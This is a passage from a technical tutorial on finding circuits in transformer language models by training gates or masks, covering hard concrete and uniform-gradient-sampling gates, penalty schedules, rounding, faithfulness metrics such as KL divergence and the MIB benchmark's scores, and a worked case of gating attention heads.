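Louizos and colleagues took a different route, with a gate that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything between. They draw a random value s as before, stretch it beyond the range from 0 to 1, and cut off whatever sticks out:

s = σ((ln(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

s̄ = s × (ζ − γ) + γ, with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1

g = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The distribution of g is called the hard concrete distribution, with location θ and temperature β. Stretching is needed because s alone never reaches 0. Five draws at location 0 and temperature 2/3 show how stretching works.

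| u | s | Stretched to (−0.1, 1.1) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(g ≠ 0) = σ(θ − β × ln(−γ / ζ)) = σ(θ + β × ln 11)

At location 0 and temperature 2/3, the probability that the gate is not closed is σ(1.599), or about 0.83. The gate is closed in 17% of draws and, by symmetry, fully open in 17%. It is partly open in the remaining 66%. At location 3 and the same temperature, the gate is closed in 1% of draws and fully open in 80%.

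The method's main advantage is that this formula changes smoothly with θ. Its sum over all gates, which is the expected number of gates that are not closed, can therefore serve directly as the penalty. The slope of the loss with respect to θ comes only from draws between 0 and 1, because a small change in θ leaves draws at exactly 0 or 1 where they are.

Louizos and colleagues trained the weights together with the gates to make the network smaller. Cao and colleagues used the same kind of gates but kept BERT's encoder weights frozen.

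Copying a temperature from one paper to another is risky. The formula above divides both the noise and the location by β, as Louizos and colleagues and Cao and colleagues do. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, print it as

s = σ((1/β) × ln(u / (1 − u)) + log α), with 1/β = 2/3

where log α is the location. Here 2/3 multiplies the noise instead of dividing it, and the location stands outside. Taken as printed, a gate at location 0 is nonzero with probability 0.97, not 0.83, and it is strictly between 0 and 1 in about 95% of draws. In the first convention, this is a temperature of 1.5. Anyone reproducing a result should compare the whole formula and, if possible, the code.

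### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson designed their method around the difference in loss between an open gate and a closed one, which is what a mask search needs. The slope of the loss at a single gate value can be a poor guide to this difference, but the average slope over all gate values from 0 to 1 equals it. For the unit that contributes 8, the average slope is 0.97 in size, which matches the true effect. The slope at a gate value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is therefore an unbiased estimate of that gate's effect, with the other gates held fixed.

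Each gate has a probability p = σ(θ) of belonging to the circuit, and w = p × (1 − p) determines how often the method explores. On each draw the gate is

- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w
- 1, with probability p − w/2
- 0, with probability 1 − p − w/2

At p = 0.5 the gate is fully open in 37.5% of draws, fully closed in 37.5% and partly open in 25%. At p = 0.9 it is partly open in only 9%. Only draws where the gate is partly open update θ. The other gates are mostly at 0 or 1, so each estimate comes from a network close to one that a binary mask would produce.

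The method is approximate because it explores many gates at once, and they can interfere with one another. Exploring one at a time would be accurate but far too slow with 32,491 connections. Li and Janson also considered estimating each gate's effect by comparing the loss in draws where it was open with the loss in draws where it was closed. This gave poor estimates, because the random settings of the other gates changed the loss much more than the gate in question did.

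In tests on two tasks in GPT-2 small, uniform gradient sampling found circuits that were closer to the original model than those found with hard concrete gates, at any given number of connections and for every replacement value tried. These tests come from the paper that proposed the method, and two tasks in one small model are limited evidence, but the argument about average slopes gives some reason to expect the advantage elsewhere.

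### What the penalty keeps

With a penalty of λ per open gate, a unit's gate stays open roughly when closing it would raise the loss by more than λ. This increase is measured with the other gates set as in the current mask, and it can differ greatly from the increase in the intact network. With the loss used earlier, the toy network gives these totals.

| Open units | Loss | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.4 |
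|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.420 | 0.720 | 1.320 | 1.620 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.403 | **0.603** | 1.003 | 1.203 |
| 1 only, or 2 only | 0.644 | 0.744 | **0.944** | 1.044 |
| None | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 | **0.974** |

Unit 3's gate always closes, since the loss is lower without that unit. Closing unit 2 as well raises the loss by 0.241, so both useful units, 1 and 2, stay open when λ is below 0.241. Closing unit 1 after unit 2 raises the loss by a further 0.330. When λ is between these two values, the best mask keeps only one of the two units, and which one is a matter of chance. Someone who trained a single mask at λ = 0.3 might report that unit 2 is irrelevant, and after a second run they might report the same of unit 1.

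The rule is only approximate because training adjusts all the gates together and can stop at a mask that isn't the best one. Values of λ from different papers also can't always be compared directly, because Louizos and colleagues sum the penalty over all gates, while Cao and colleagues average it. When the penalty is averaged over 1,000 gates, λ = 1 means a penalty of 0.001 per gate.

The form of the penalty also affects training. Csordás and colleagues penalise the sum of the θ values, which pushes every gate towards closed with the same force, whatever its θ. The hard concrete penalty pushes with a force proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the gate is not zero, so the force is weak when a gate is almost certainly open or closed.

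A penalty can also favour some circuits over others of the same size. Li and Janson increase the penalty on a connection by up to 50% if few other connections of the same component are in the circuit, so that the circuit runs through fewer components.

### Schedules and targets

If the full penalty applies from the first step, training may close gates before it is clear which ones the task needs. Cao and colleagues keep the penalty weight λ at zero for the first 25% of training, raise it linearly over the next 50%, and then hold it constant.

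Choosing λ doesn't tell the researcher how many gates will stay open. Bhaskar and colleagues instead choose a target sparsity t, the share of gates to close, and let training find the price. If the current sparsity is s, they add to the loss

λ₁ × (t − s) + λ₂ × (t − s)²

Training adjusts the gates to lower the loss and, at the same time, adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. While the mask falls short of the target, t − s is positive and λ₁ grows, which increases the penalty on open gates. If the mask overshoots, λ₁ shrinks. This is a Lagrangian method, the standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty.

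The survival rule still holds, but the threshold changes during training. Suppose t = 0.95, s = 0.90, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 10. The penalty then falls at a rate of λ₁ + 2 × λ₂ × (t − s) = 3 per unit of sparsity. Closing one of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections raises the sparsity by 1/32,491, which lowers the penalty by about 0.00009. A connection survives at that moment if closing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than that.

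On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps and raised the target sparsity from zero to its final value over the first 2,500. Their runs usually ended slightly below the target, so they recommend setting it above 1, even though no mask can reach that sparsity. They used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B.

### Rounding the gates

Binarisation turns the trained gates into a mask of zeros and ones. Csordás and colleagues and Li and Janson both follow the usual rule of opening every gate whose probability exceeds 0.5. Rounding is harmless if training has already pushed the gates close to 0 or 1. Otherwise the rounded network may behave very differently from the trained one.

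In the toy network, gates of 0.45 on units 1 and 2 and 0 on unit 3 give a sum of 0.54, which produces the right answer. Rounding closes both gates and leaves a sum of 0. Rounding can also remove much of the signal in a larger network. Suppose 40 of 1,000 gates end at 1 and the other 960 at 0.05. If the units contribute equally, those 960 gates together let through as much signal as 48 open gates, and a threshold of 0.5 removes all of it.

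Bhaskar and colleagues instead average all the gate values, treat the result as the share of gates that should stay open, and search for the threshold that gives this share. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example the average is 0.088, so 88 of the 1,000 gates would stay open, made up of the 40 strong ones and 48 of the 960 weak ones. The weak gates all have the same value, so the choice of 48 would be arbitrary. No threshold can fix a mask that depends on many slightly open gates. Anyone reporting a circuit should therefore measure the rounded mask. Comparing its loss with the loss just before rounding shows how much rounding increased the loss.

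Csordás and colleagues sample gates as 0 or 1 during training, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A gate with a 0.6 probability of being open is closed in 40% of the training draws but always open in the final mask.

### What the mask has to match

So far "loss" could mean two different things. A label-matching objective measures how well the gated network gives the right answers:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer)

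A model-matching objective measures how closely the gated network reproduces the original network's outputs, right or wrong. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible answers:

KL = sum of p(original) × ln(p(original) / p(gated))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the original network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. A mask that closes some interfering heads raises the right answer to 0.9. The label-matching loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so training on labels favors the mask over the intact network. The KL divergence from the original network's output rises from 0, its minimum, to 0.31, so training to match the model penalizes the same improvement.

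When the network gets a question wrong, training the gates to match the correct label rewards any combination of gates that produces the right answer. That combination might expose a mechanism that other heads normally outweigh, or the mechanism might exist only under that mask.

The risk depends on how much room the model has to improve. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add and multiply almost perfectly, then froze it and trained a mask for each operation, so the labels were practically the same as the network's own answers. Nam and colleagues trained gates on mathematical and commonsense reasoning, where the models had much more room to improve.

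| Method | Units | Gate | What training or scoring uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Heads | Derivative score | Labels |
| Cao and colleagues | Weights, neurons or larger blocks | Hard concrete | Labels, with a trained classifier |
| Csordás and colleagues | Weights | Gumbel-sigmoid, straight-through | Labels |
| Nam and colleagues | Heads | Soft gate | The actual next words of the text |
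| Li and Janson | Connections | Uniform gradient sampling | The model's own output |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Connections | Hard concrete | The model's own output |

IBCircuit and the parameter-decomposition methods from the previous section also match the model's output, while the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparse models had to reach a target loss on labels.

Label-matching is sometimes the right choice. Cao and colleagues asked whether BERT encodes parts of speech. BERT doesn't output parts of speech, so they could only match labels, which made their comparison with randomly reset weights especially important. Nam and colleagues wanted to find heads that interfere with a task, and only an objective that rewards better answers would close those heads because they interfere.

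Model-matching may keep units that have little to do with the task, because the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary includes differences in how probability is divided among wrong answers. A low divergence also doesn't prove that the circuit works the way the full network does, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. Model-matching is still the better default for claims about how a model performs a task, because it doesn't reward a circuit for outperforming the model.

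### A procedure

1. Choose the units and the replacement value, and split the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Bhaskar and colleagues did this because earlier studies had evaluated circuits on the prompts they used to find them.
2. Measure the loss with all gates open and with all gates closed. Every later result should lie between these two or have an explanation.
3. Compute the derivative score for every unit. If there are only a few hundred units, close them one at a time as well.
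4. Choose the objective. Match the model's output unless the task is one the model has no output for, or the aim is to find interfering units.
5. Start all the gates mostly open. Csordás and colleagues start at a probability of 0.9, and Li and Janson at about 0.73. Li and Janson found that random starting values gave worse circuits.
6. Train with a low penalty or target at first and raise it gradually. Repeat the run at several prices. Cao and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 5, 25 and 125 when they wanted the smallest subnetworks, and kept the largest that left accuracy within 10% of a fully retrained model.
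7. During training, record the loss, the sparsity and the share of gates between 0.1 and 0.9.
8. Round the gates and measure the loss again on the test set.
9. Check the survival rule on the rounded mask. Closing any open gate should raise the loss by more than the price, and opening any closed gate should lower it by less.
10. Repeat the run with other seeds before naming any particular unit as important.

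### When training goes wrong

Some runs get stuck at low sparsity, with far more open gates than the task should need. With hard concrete gates, one cause is starting the gates too far open. At location 5 and temperature 2/3, the penalty's gradient is about 100 times smaller than at location 0, and the loss gradient is also close to zero because nearly every sampled gate value is exactly 1. Bhaskar and colleagues' runs got stuck at low sparsity when they gated only connections. They solved this by also giving each component a gate that closes all its outgoing connections at once. For CodeLlama-13B, they also set a separate sparsity target for these component gates.

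Training can also leave gates partly open. Li and Janson found that many of their hard concrete gates still had θ near zero after 10,000 batches, though keeping or removing these connections generally made little difference to performance. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a handful of gates moved towards fully open or fully closed. Partly open gates cause a further problem when the replacement values are trained too, because a value can adapt to being mixed with the unit's real output rather than to replacing it. Li and Janson therefore update a replacement value only through connections that are fully closed in the current draw.

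Collapse is the opposite of getting stuck. Training closes nearly every gate, and the loss ends close to the value measured in step 2 with all gates closed. In the toy network this happens at any λ above 0.330. Collapse is a particular risk when a task needs several units together, because once one of them closes, the others no longer help and the penalty closes them too. Using a smaller λ, or waiting longer before raising it, gives training more time to find the whole group.

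The range between too little and too much pressure can be narrow. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble finding it on a three-layer transformer built to reverse lists, where the right circuit was known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit exactly once they trained for 6,000 steps and raised the target over the first 5,900.

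## Measuring how well the gated network matches the original

Once the gates are rounded, the mask defines a network that can be run. Faithfulness is how closely that network's outputs match the original's on the task. There are several measures of faithfulness, and the same mask can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence

Task accuracy is the share of prompts that the gated network answers correctly. If the original network makes mistakes, agreement is a better measure of the match. Agreement is the share of prompts on which both networks give the same answer, right or wrong.

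The logit difference is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a particular wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the network gives those two answers. The KL divergence described in the previous section compares the full set of probabilities.

Suppose the original network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, while the gated network gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

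0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.091

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table adds a second mask with almost the same divergence.

| Network | Right answer | Wrong answer | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Mask A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Mask B | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.59 | 0.09 |

All three networks choose the right answer, so they have the same accuracy. KL divergence doesn't distinguish the two masks either, although mask A keeps only 29% of the original logit difference and mask B increases it to 187%. Reporting both KL divergence and logit difference is therefore worthwhile.

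A divergence of 0.09 means little without a reference point. If the network with all gates closed gives each answer 0.5, its divergence from the original is 0.19, and mask A has closed only about half of that gap. The benchmark *MIB* builds the reference point into its score:

faithfulness = (m of gated network − m with all gates closed) / (m of original − m with all gates closed)

Here m is the average logit difference. A score of 0 means the mask does no better than closing every gate, and 1 means it matches the original network.

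The score also depends on the replacement value. If the network with all gates closed gives both names equal logits, mask A scores 0.29. If the closed gates instead pass on activations from a prompt with the names swapped, that network may favor the wrong name as strongly as the original favors the right one, with a logit difference of −1.39. The same outputs from mask A then score 0.65.

### The comparisons a score needs

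The final score should come from prompts that weren't used to train the mask, because thousands of gates can overfit a few hundred examples. For indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. *MIB* keeps a private test set for this task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

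The mask also needs to score better than random masks with the same number of open gates. With gates on connections, a random choice may leave no route from input to output, which makes it too easy to beat. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached the required size, and drew 100 such circuits for each comparison. A very small circuit can still pass this test easily, since a random circuit of the same size will almost never contain the parts that the task needs. Making the random circuits larger than the candidate makes the test harder.

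The complement mask closes exactly the units that the original mask kept and opens all the others. Running both masks gives four possible results.

| | Complement fails the task | Complement performs the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mask performs the task | The kept units are sufficient and, as a group, necessary | The network has another route |
| Mask fails the task | The kept units matter but need others | The kept units are neither sufficient nor necessary |

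The three-unit network from the first section gives the right answer whether the mask keeps only unit 1 or removes only unit 1, so the function isn't confined to unit 1. Csordás and colleagues inverted their masks over individual weights in the same way.

A complement that fails may have lost something general, such as the ability to produce sensible text. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore applied the closures for one task to other tasks as well. They call the share of performance lost "kill", where 1 means as much harm as closing every candidate unit, and define

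net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill) on the other tasks

Suppose removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The −0.2 is an improvement, and it counts as 0 so that it doesn't offset the damage to other tasks. The average kill on the four other tasks is then 0.1, so net is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Without this correction, a large drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports that removing a 35-unit circuit found with a trained mask cut a Llama model's accuracy on IOI by 69%. Removing a circuit found with integrated gradients (which averages derivative scores over several steps) cut it by only 5.67%, even though that circuit was larger, averaging 47.67 units. The trained mask evidently found units that mattered much more, but the drop on IOI alone doesn't show that those units are specific to IOI.

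A mask's score at one sparsity may be good by chance, so studies should score masks at a range of sizes, including sizes at which the mask begins to fail. They should plot the scores of random masks on the same graph.

### How the score depends on the experiment

Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and changed the test. They list six choices in such an experiment:

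- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output or single connections
- what replacement value to use
- whether to act at every position in the text or only some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

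Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components at particular positions with their average activations. Gating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Gating at every position also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that gated connections at particular positions, which best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed, had a median score well above 100%.

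The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the original's. Suppose the original has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the original's logit difference, so an average near 100% can include large errors in both directions that cancel out.

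Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. A value of zero removes the information that a name is needed at all, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. An average over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but their scores aren't comparable. Miller and colleagues advise stating the whole procedure and testing a circuit of connections by replacing connections.

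*MIB* later standardised the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the formula so that scores from different methods could be compared, though this doesn't ensure that the scores are correct. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether a standard score picks the better of two circuits. They made many equal-sized variants of known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. They scored each variant by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured its agreement with the original network on 100 others. For the year-comparison task, they measured how often the circuit completed the date range with a later year instead of measuring agreement. They counted a pair as misranked if the KL score favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts.

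| Circuits compared | Replacement value | Pairs misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Variants, four tasks in trained language models | Another prompt | 4.4–7.8% |
| Variants, ten models with built-in circuits | Another prompt | 0.7–16.3% |
| Variants, comparing years in GPT-2 small | Zero | 53.4% |
| Outputs of four discovery methods, four tasks | Another prompt | 13.2–24.4% |

On the year-comparison task, the misranking rate was only 4.4% when activations from another prompt replaced the gated-off ones. When zeros replaced them, the circuits that the KL score wrongly preferred gave a later year an average of 25.5 percentage points less often than the circuits they were ranked above.

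Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which change the inputs that the remaining units receive. When they restored selected signals from the original network, the preference reversed in 96 of 100 persistent cases, though they had selected those cases. Some misranking is unavoidable because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. A shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer but hardly affects the divergence. Their measure of the better circuit also comes from a network with replaced signals, so it isn't independent evidence of how the original works. Still, the misranking between variants under zero replacement is too frequent and too large to dismiss for these reasons. The problem was much smaller under replacement from other prompts, with an average loss of between 1.2 and 4 points in the trained language models.

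### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

Their equivalence test measures the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the original. If the two perform alike, this share should be near one half, and the test allows a deviation of 0.1. The test does not measure the size of the difference, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest can pass.

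The independence test checks whether the complement's score on a prompt carries information about the original network's score on that prompt. It should carry none if the circuit alone performs the task.

Their minimality test checks the circuit for unnecessary connections. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the added connections and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task, gives a baseline for how much the score changes when a connection that presumably does nothing is removed. A connection in the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than this baseline.

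Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from small transformers whose circuits were known by construction, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for comparing years, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about 50% in the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

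A circuit that fails these tests can still be meaningful. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Geng and colleagues found that the IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of held-out prompts, so a circuit can reproduce nearly every answer and still fail a test of equal performance. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference, and a small sample makes passing easier.

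Their results for removing circuits give reason for caution about the complement mask. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, closing the IOI circuit or the year circuit did more harm than closing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zero. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. The kill and net scores of Vaidyanathan and colleagues address the damage to other tasks, but they still depend on the replacement value.

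### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained network, so researchers also test their methods on networks whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training, and the program determines which connections the network uses. Researchers commonly use two such networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes what proportion of the characters so far are an "x". Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

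Even here, the correct circuit depends on the replacement value. In the "x" network, one connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* counted this connection as part of the true circuit, but the three methods it tested used replacement values from other inputs, so the connection had no effect on their results. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit to match the replacement value and had all three methods score connections, each method recovered both circuits perfectly.

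InterpBench instead trains small transformers to contain a specified circuit. Because their weights come from training, they are more like ordinary networks. The benchmark's answer key lists whole components, and Geng and colleagues found that copying its list of connections could leave out contributions that the circuit needs. They therefore kept every outgoing connection of each listed component and checked that the outputs stayed the same.

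*MIB* used this approach to train a model with a known circuit for IOI. It scores a method by the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted a sparse regression to recorded activations. On InterpBench models, their method matched the accuracy of two derivative-based methods in much less time. They didn't compare it with mask training.

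### What the MIB benchmark found

*MIB* also tests methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions. *MIB* uses a model for a task only if the model answers correctly at least 75% of the time.

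*MIB* takes circuits of several sizes from each method, starting at 0.1% of the connections, and plots their faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD. CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the original, while CMD increases with any deviation from it, so a CMD of 0 is best. A claim about how the model works should therefore rely on CMD.

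CMD barely reflects how well very small circuits perform, because it weights all sizes on a linear scale. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 1% of the connections and everything with more would score about 0.01, which is excellent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a logarithmic scale for this reason.

*MIB* compared one mask-training method, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, with several methods that score each connection separately. The table gives CMD on the three combinations of model and task where mask training could run, and the ranking score on the model with a known circuit. "Integrated gradients" here averages derivative scores over several steps between the corrupted and the original activations.

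| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Testing each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Derivative score | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mask training | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mask training matched the best derivative-based method on GPT-2, but was slightly behind it on one Qwen task and well behind on the other. It needed too much memory to run on the other eight combinations of model and task. Testing each connection directly was the best method on GPT-2 but did poorly elsewhere, possibly because it was so slow that *MIB* had to use fewer examples.

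The ranking partly depends on how the test replaces activations. *MIB* replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from corrupted inputs, and methods that used the same replacement to find their circuits did best. On GPT-2, the derivative score had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted inputs and 0.30 when it used optimal constants.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams, with no clear winner. One team used integrated-gradient scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's gates, then averaged the result with three sets of derivative-based scores. This gave a CMD of 0.04 on the Qwen multiple-choice task, the best in the comparison, so gates and derivative-based scores can work well together.

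Results from 2026 have not settled the ranking. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a gradient-based scoring method called RelP on Llama-3.1. Compared with the scores in the original *MIB* paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, testing their own method, trained gates on attention heads. On *MIB*'s public test set, a single run beat the published circuits of a recent attribution method on kill, net and CMD. Neither study compares RelP with trained gates. For a large model, starting with a derivative-based score still takes less compute, and training gates from those scores is a reasonable next step.

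### Large models trained on natural text

Recovering a circuit from Tracr or InterpBench shows that a method can find a compact circuit when one exists. A language model trained on ordinary text may instead spread a function over many units or split it among several routes. Nobody knows how often this happens, so we can't estimate from success on the built-in circuits how often the method will be right about such a model. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a simple circuit under matching replacement values is unlikely to do better on a harder one.

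Circuits that researchers identified by hand are a poor substitute for a circuit known to be correct. Part of the evidence for IBCircuit, for example, was that it recovered the hand-identified heads for IOI. But if about a fifth of the connections in the published circuit are unnecessary, a method that correctly leaves them out will score worse when compared against it.

*MIB*'s scores on ordinary models don't require a known true circuit, but they compare only outputs, on short prompts with a fixed format. Two circuits with different units could have the same CMD. Without the true circuit, the best possible CMD for a given model and task is also hard to determine, so it is unclear how much of the mechanism a circuit with a CMD of 0.03 is missing.

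## A worked case with attention heads

Even a large language model has only hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so a researcher can train a gate on every head and look at each result. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) did this for a translation model in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, but they continued training some of its weights along with the gates. Nam and colleagues kept the weights frozen, so their method, causal head gating, is the better guide to the original network.

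### Gates on a network that keeps learning

The encoder of the translation model had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. Before adding any gates, Voita and colleagues traced the intact model's predictions back through the network to estimate each head's share of the contribution, and found that a few heads in each layer accounted for most of it. Many of these heads had recognisable functions. Some nearly always attended to the next or previous word. Others linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, at least 10% more accurately than a rule based on the usual distance between such words. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

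They then multiplied each head's output by a hard concrete gate, added a penalty for each open gate, and continued training from the trained model. They trained the encoder's weights along with the gates but kept the decoder's weights fixed, so that the decoder couldn't take over the functions of closed encoder heads.

With 4 of its 48 encoder heads open, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU points when translating film subtitles from English to Russian. On WMT, a more complex set of translation data, 10 open heads kept it within 0.15 points of the full model. The heads with recognisable functions tended to close last, and a model with 17 open heads still had all the functions that Voita and colleagues had identified.

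The original model did not necessarily translate with four heads. In the three-unit network from the first section, unit 1 contributes 0.6, which isn't sufficient when the sum must exceed 1.0. If the weights can change, training can double that contribution to 1.2 while it closes the other two gates. Unit 1 is then sufficient alone, but only because training changed the weights.

Something similar happened in the translation model, where Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" to the remaining heads as more heads closed. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. When they gated all 144 heads of the encoder and decoder together, the model scored 29.62 BLEU on WMT with 75 heads open, against 29.6 for the full model. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the heads in a different translation model without retraining its weights.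 Their cruder way of choosing heads may explain part of that gap, but the retraining in Voita and colleagues' work is an obvious explanation for some of it.

With 26 heads open, the gated model scored 28.90, while a model with the same arrangement of heads scored lower, at 28.41, when trained from random weights. The remaining heads therefore kept something useful from the original model. The best evidence about the original is still the analysis Voita and colleagues did before they changed it, and the gates support that analysis because they first closed the heads it ranked as unimportant.

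### Where to attach the gate

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per position. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. This gives the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, each of which can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

A gate on a head must therefore act before the projection. Zeroing the first 64 numbers after the projection removes part of every head's contribution without fully removing any head. This mistake is easy to make because software often exposes the output of the whole attention layer, where 64 consecutive numbers look like one head.

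Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing program and measured its effect. GPT-2 small was given four words followed by the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang closed each of the 144 heads in turn, once correctly and once after the projection. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001. Researchers can avoid the problem by closing one gate and checking that only that head's numbers change at the input to the projection.

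### Three fits

Nam and colleagues attach the gates at the right point. Each head has a gate g = σ(θ) between 0 and 1, and a closed gate passes on zero. The loss is

loss = −ln(probability of the target text) − λ × sum of θ over all heads

The gated model assigns this probability to the text that should follow the prompt, such as an answer or a worked solution. In this formula, a positive λ rewards open gates and a negative λ rewards closed ones, whereas in the earlier sections λ was the penalty for an open gate.

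The procedure goes as follows.

1. Collect prompts together with the text that should follow each one. There is no need for corrupted prompts or a fixed template.
2. Freeze the model's weights and attach a gate to every head.
3. Train the gates with λ = 0.
4. Make two copies of the result. Continue training one copy with λ above zero to get a set of gates called G⁺, and the other with λ below zero to get G⁻.
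5. Compare the two values for each head and assign it a role.
6. Repeat everything with other seeds. Nam and colleagues used ten for each combination of model and task.

With λ = 0, training opens the gates on useful heads and closes the gates on harmful ones, but an essential head and one that makes no difference can both end with a gate near 1. The push in step 4 separates them by moving every θ with the same small force, up for G⁺ and down for G⁻. The gate on a head that makes no difference drifts to 1 in G⁺ and to 0 in G⁻, while the gate on an essential head stays near 1 in both.

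The push has to stay small compared with the effect of the task, so Nam and colleagues limit the range of θ that it acts on. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, which reuses the method, sets the limits at −4 and 4. The two fits also need the same starting point. If they started from different random values, they might settle on different groups of heads that can each do the task, and the difference between G⁺ and G⁻ would no longer show the effect of the push alone.

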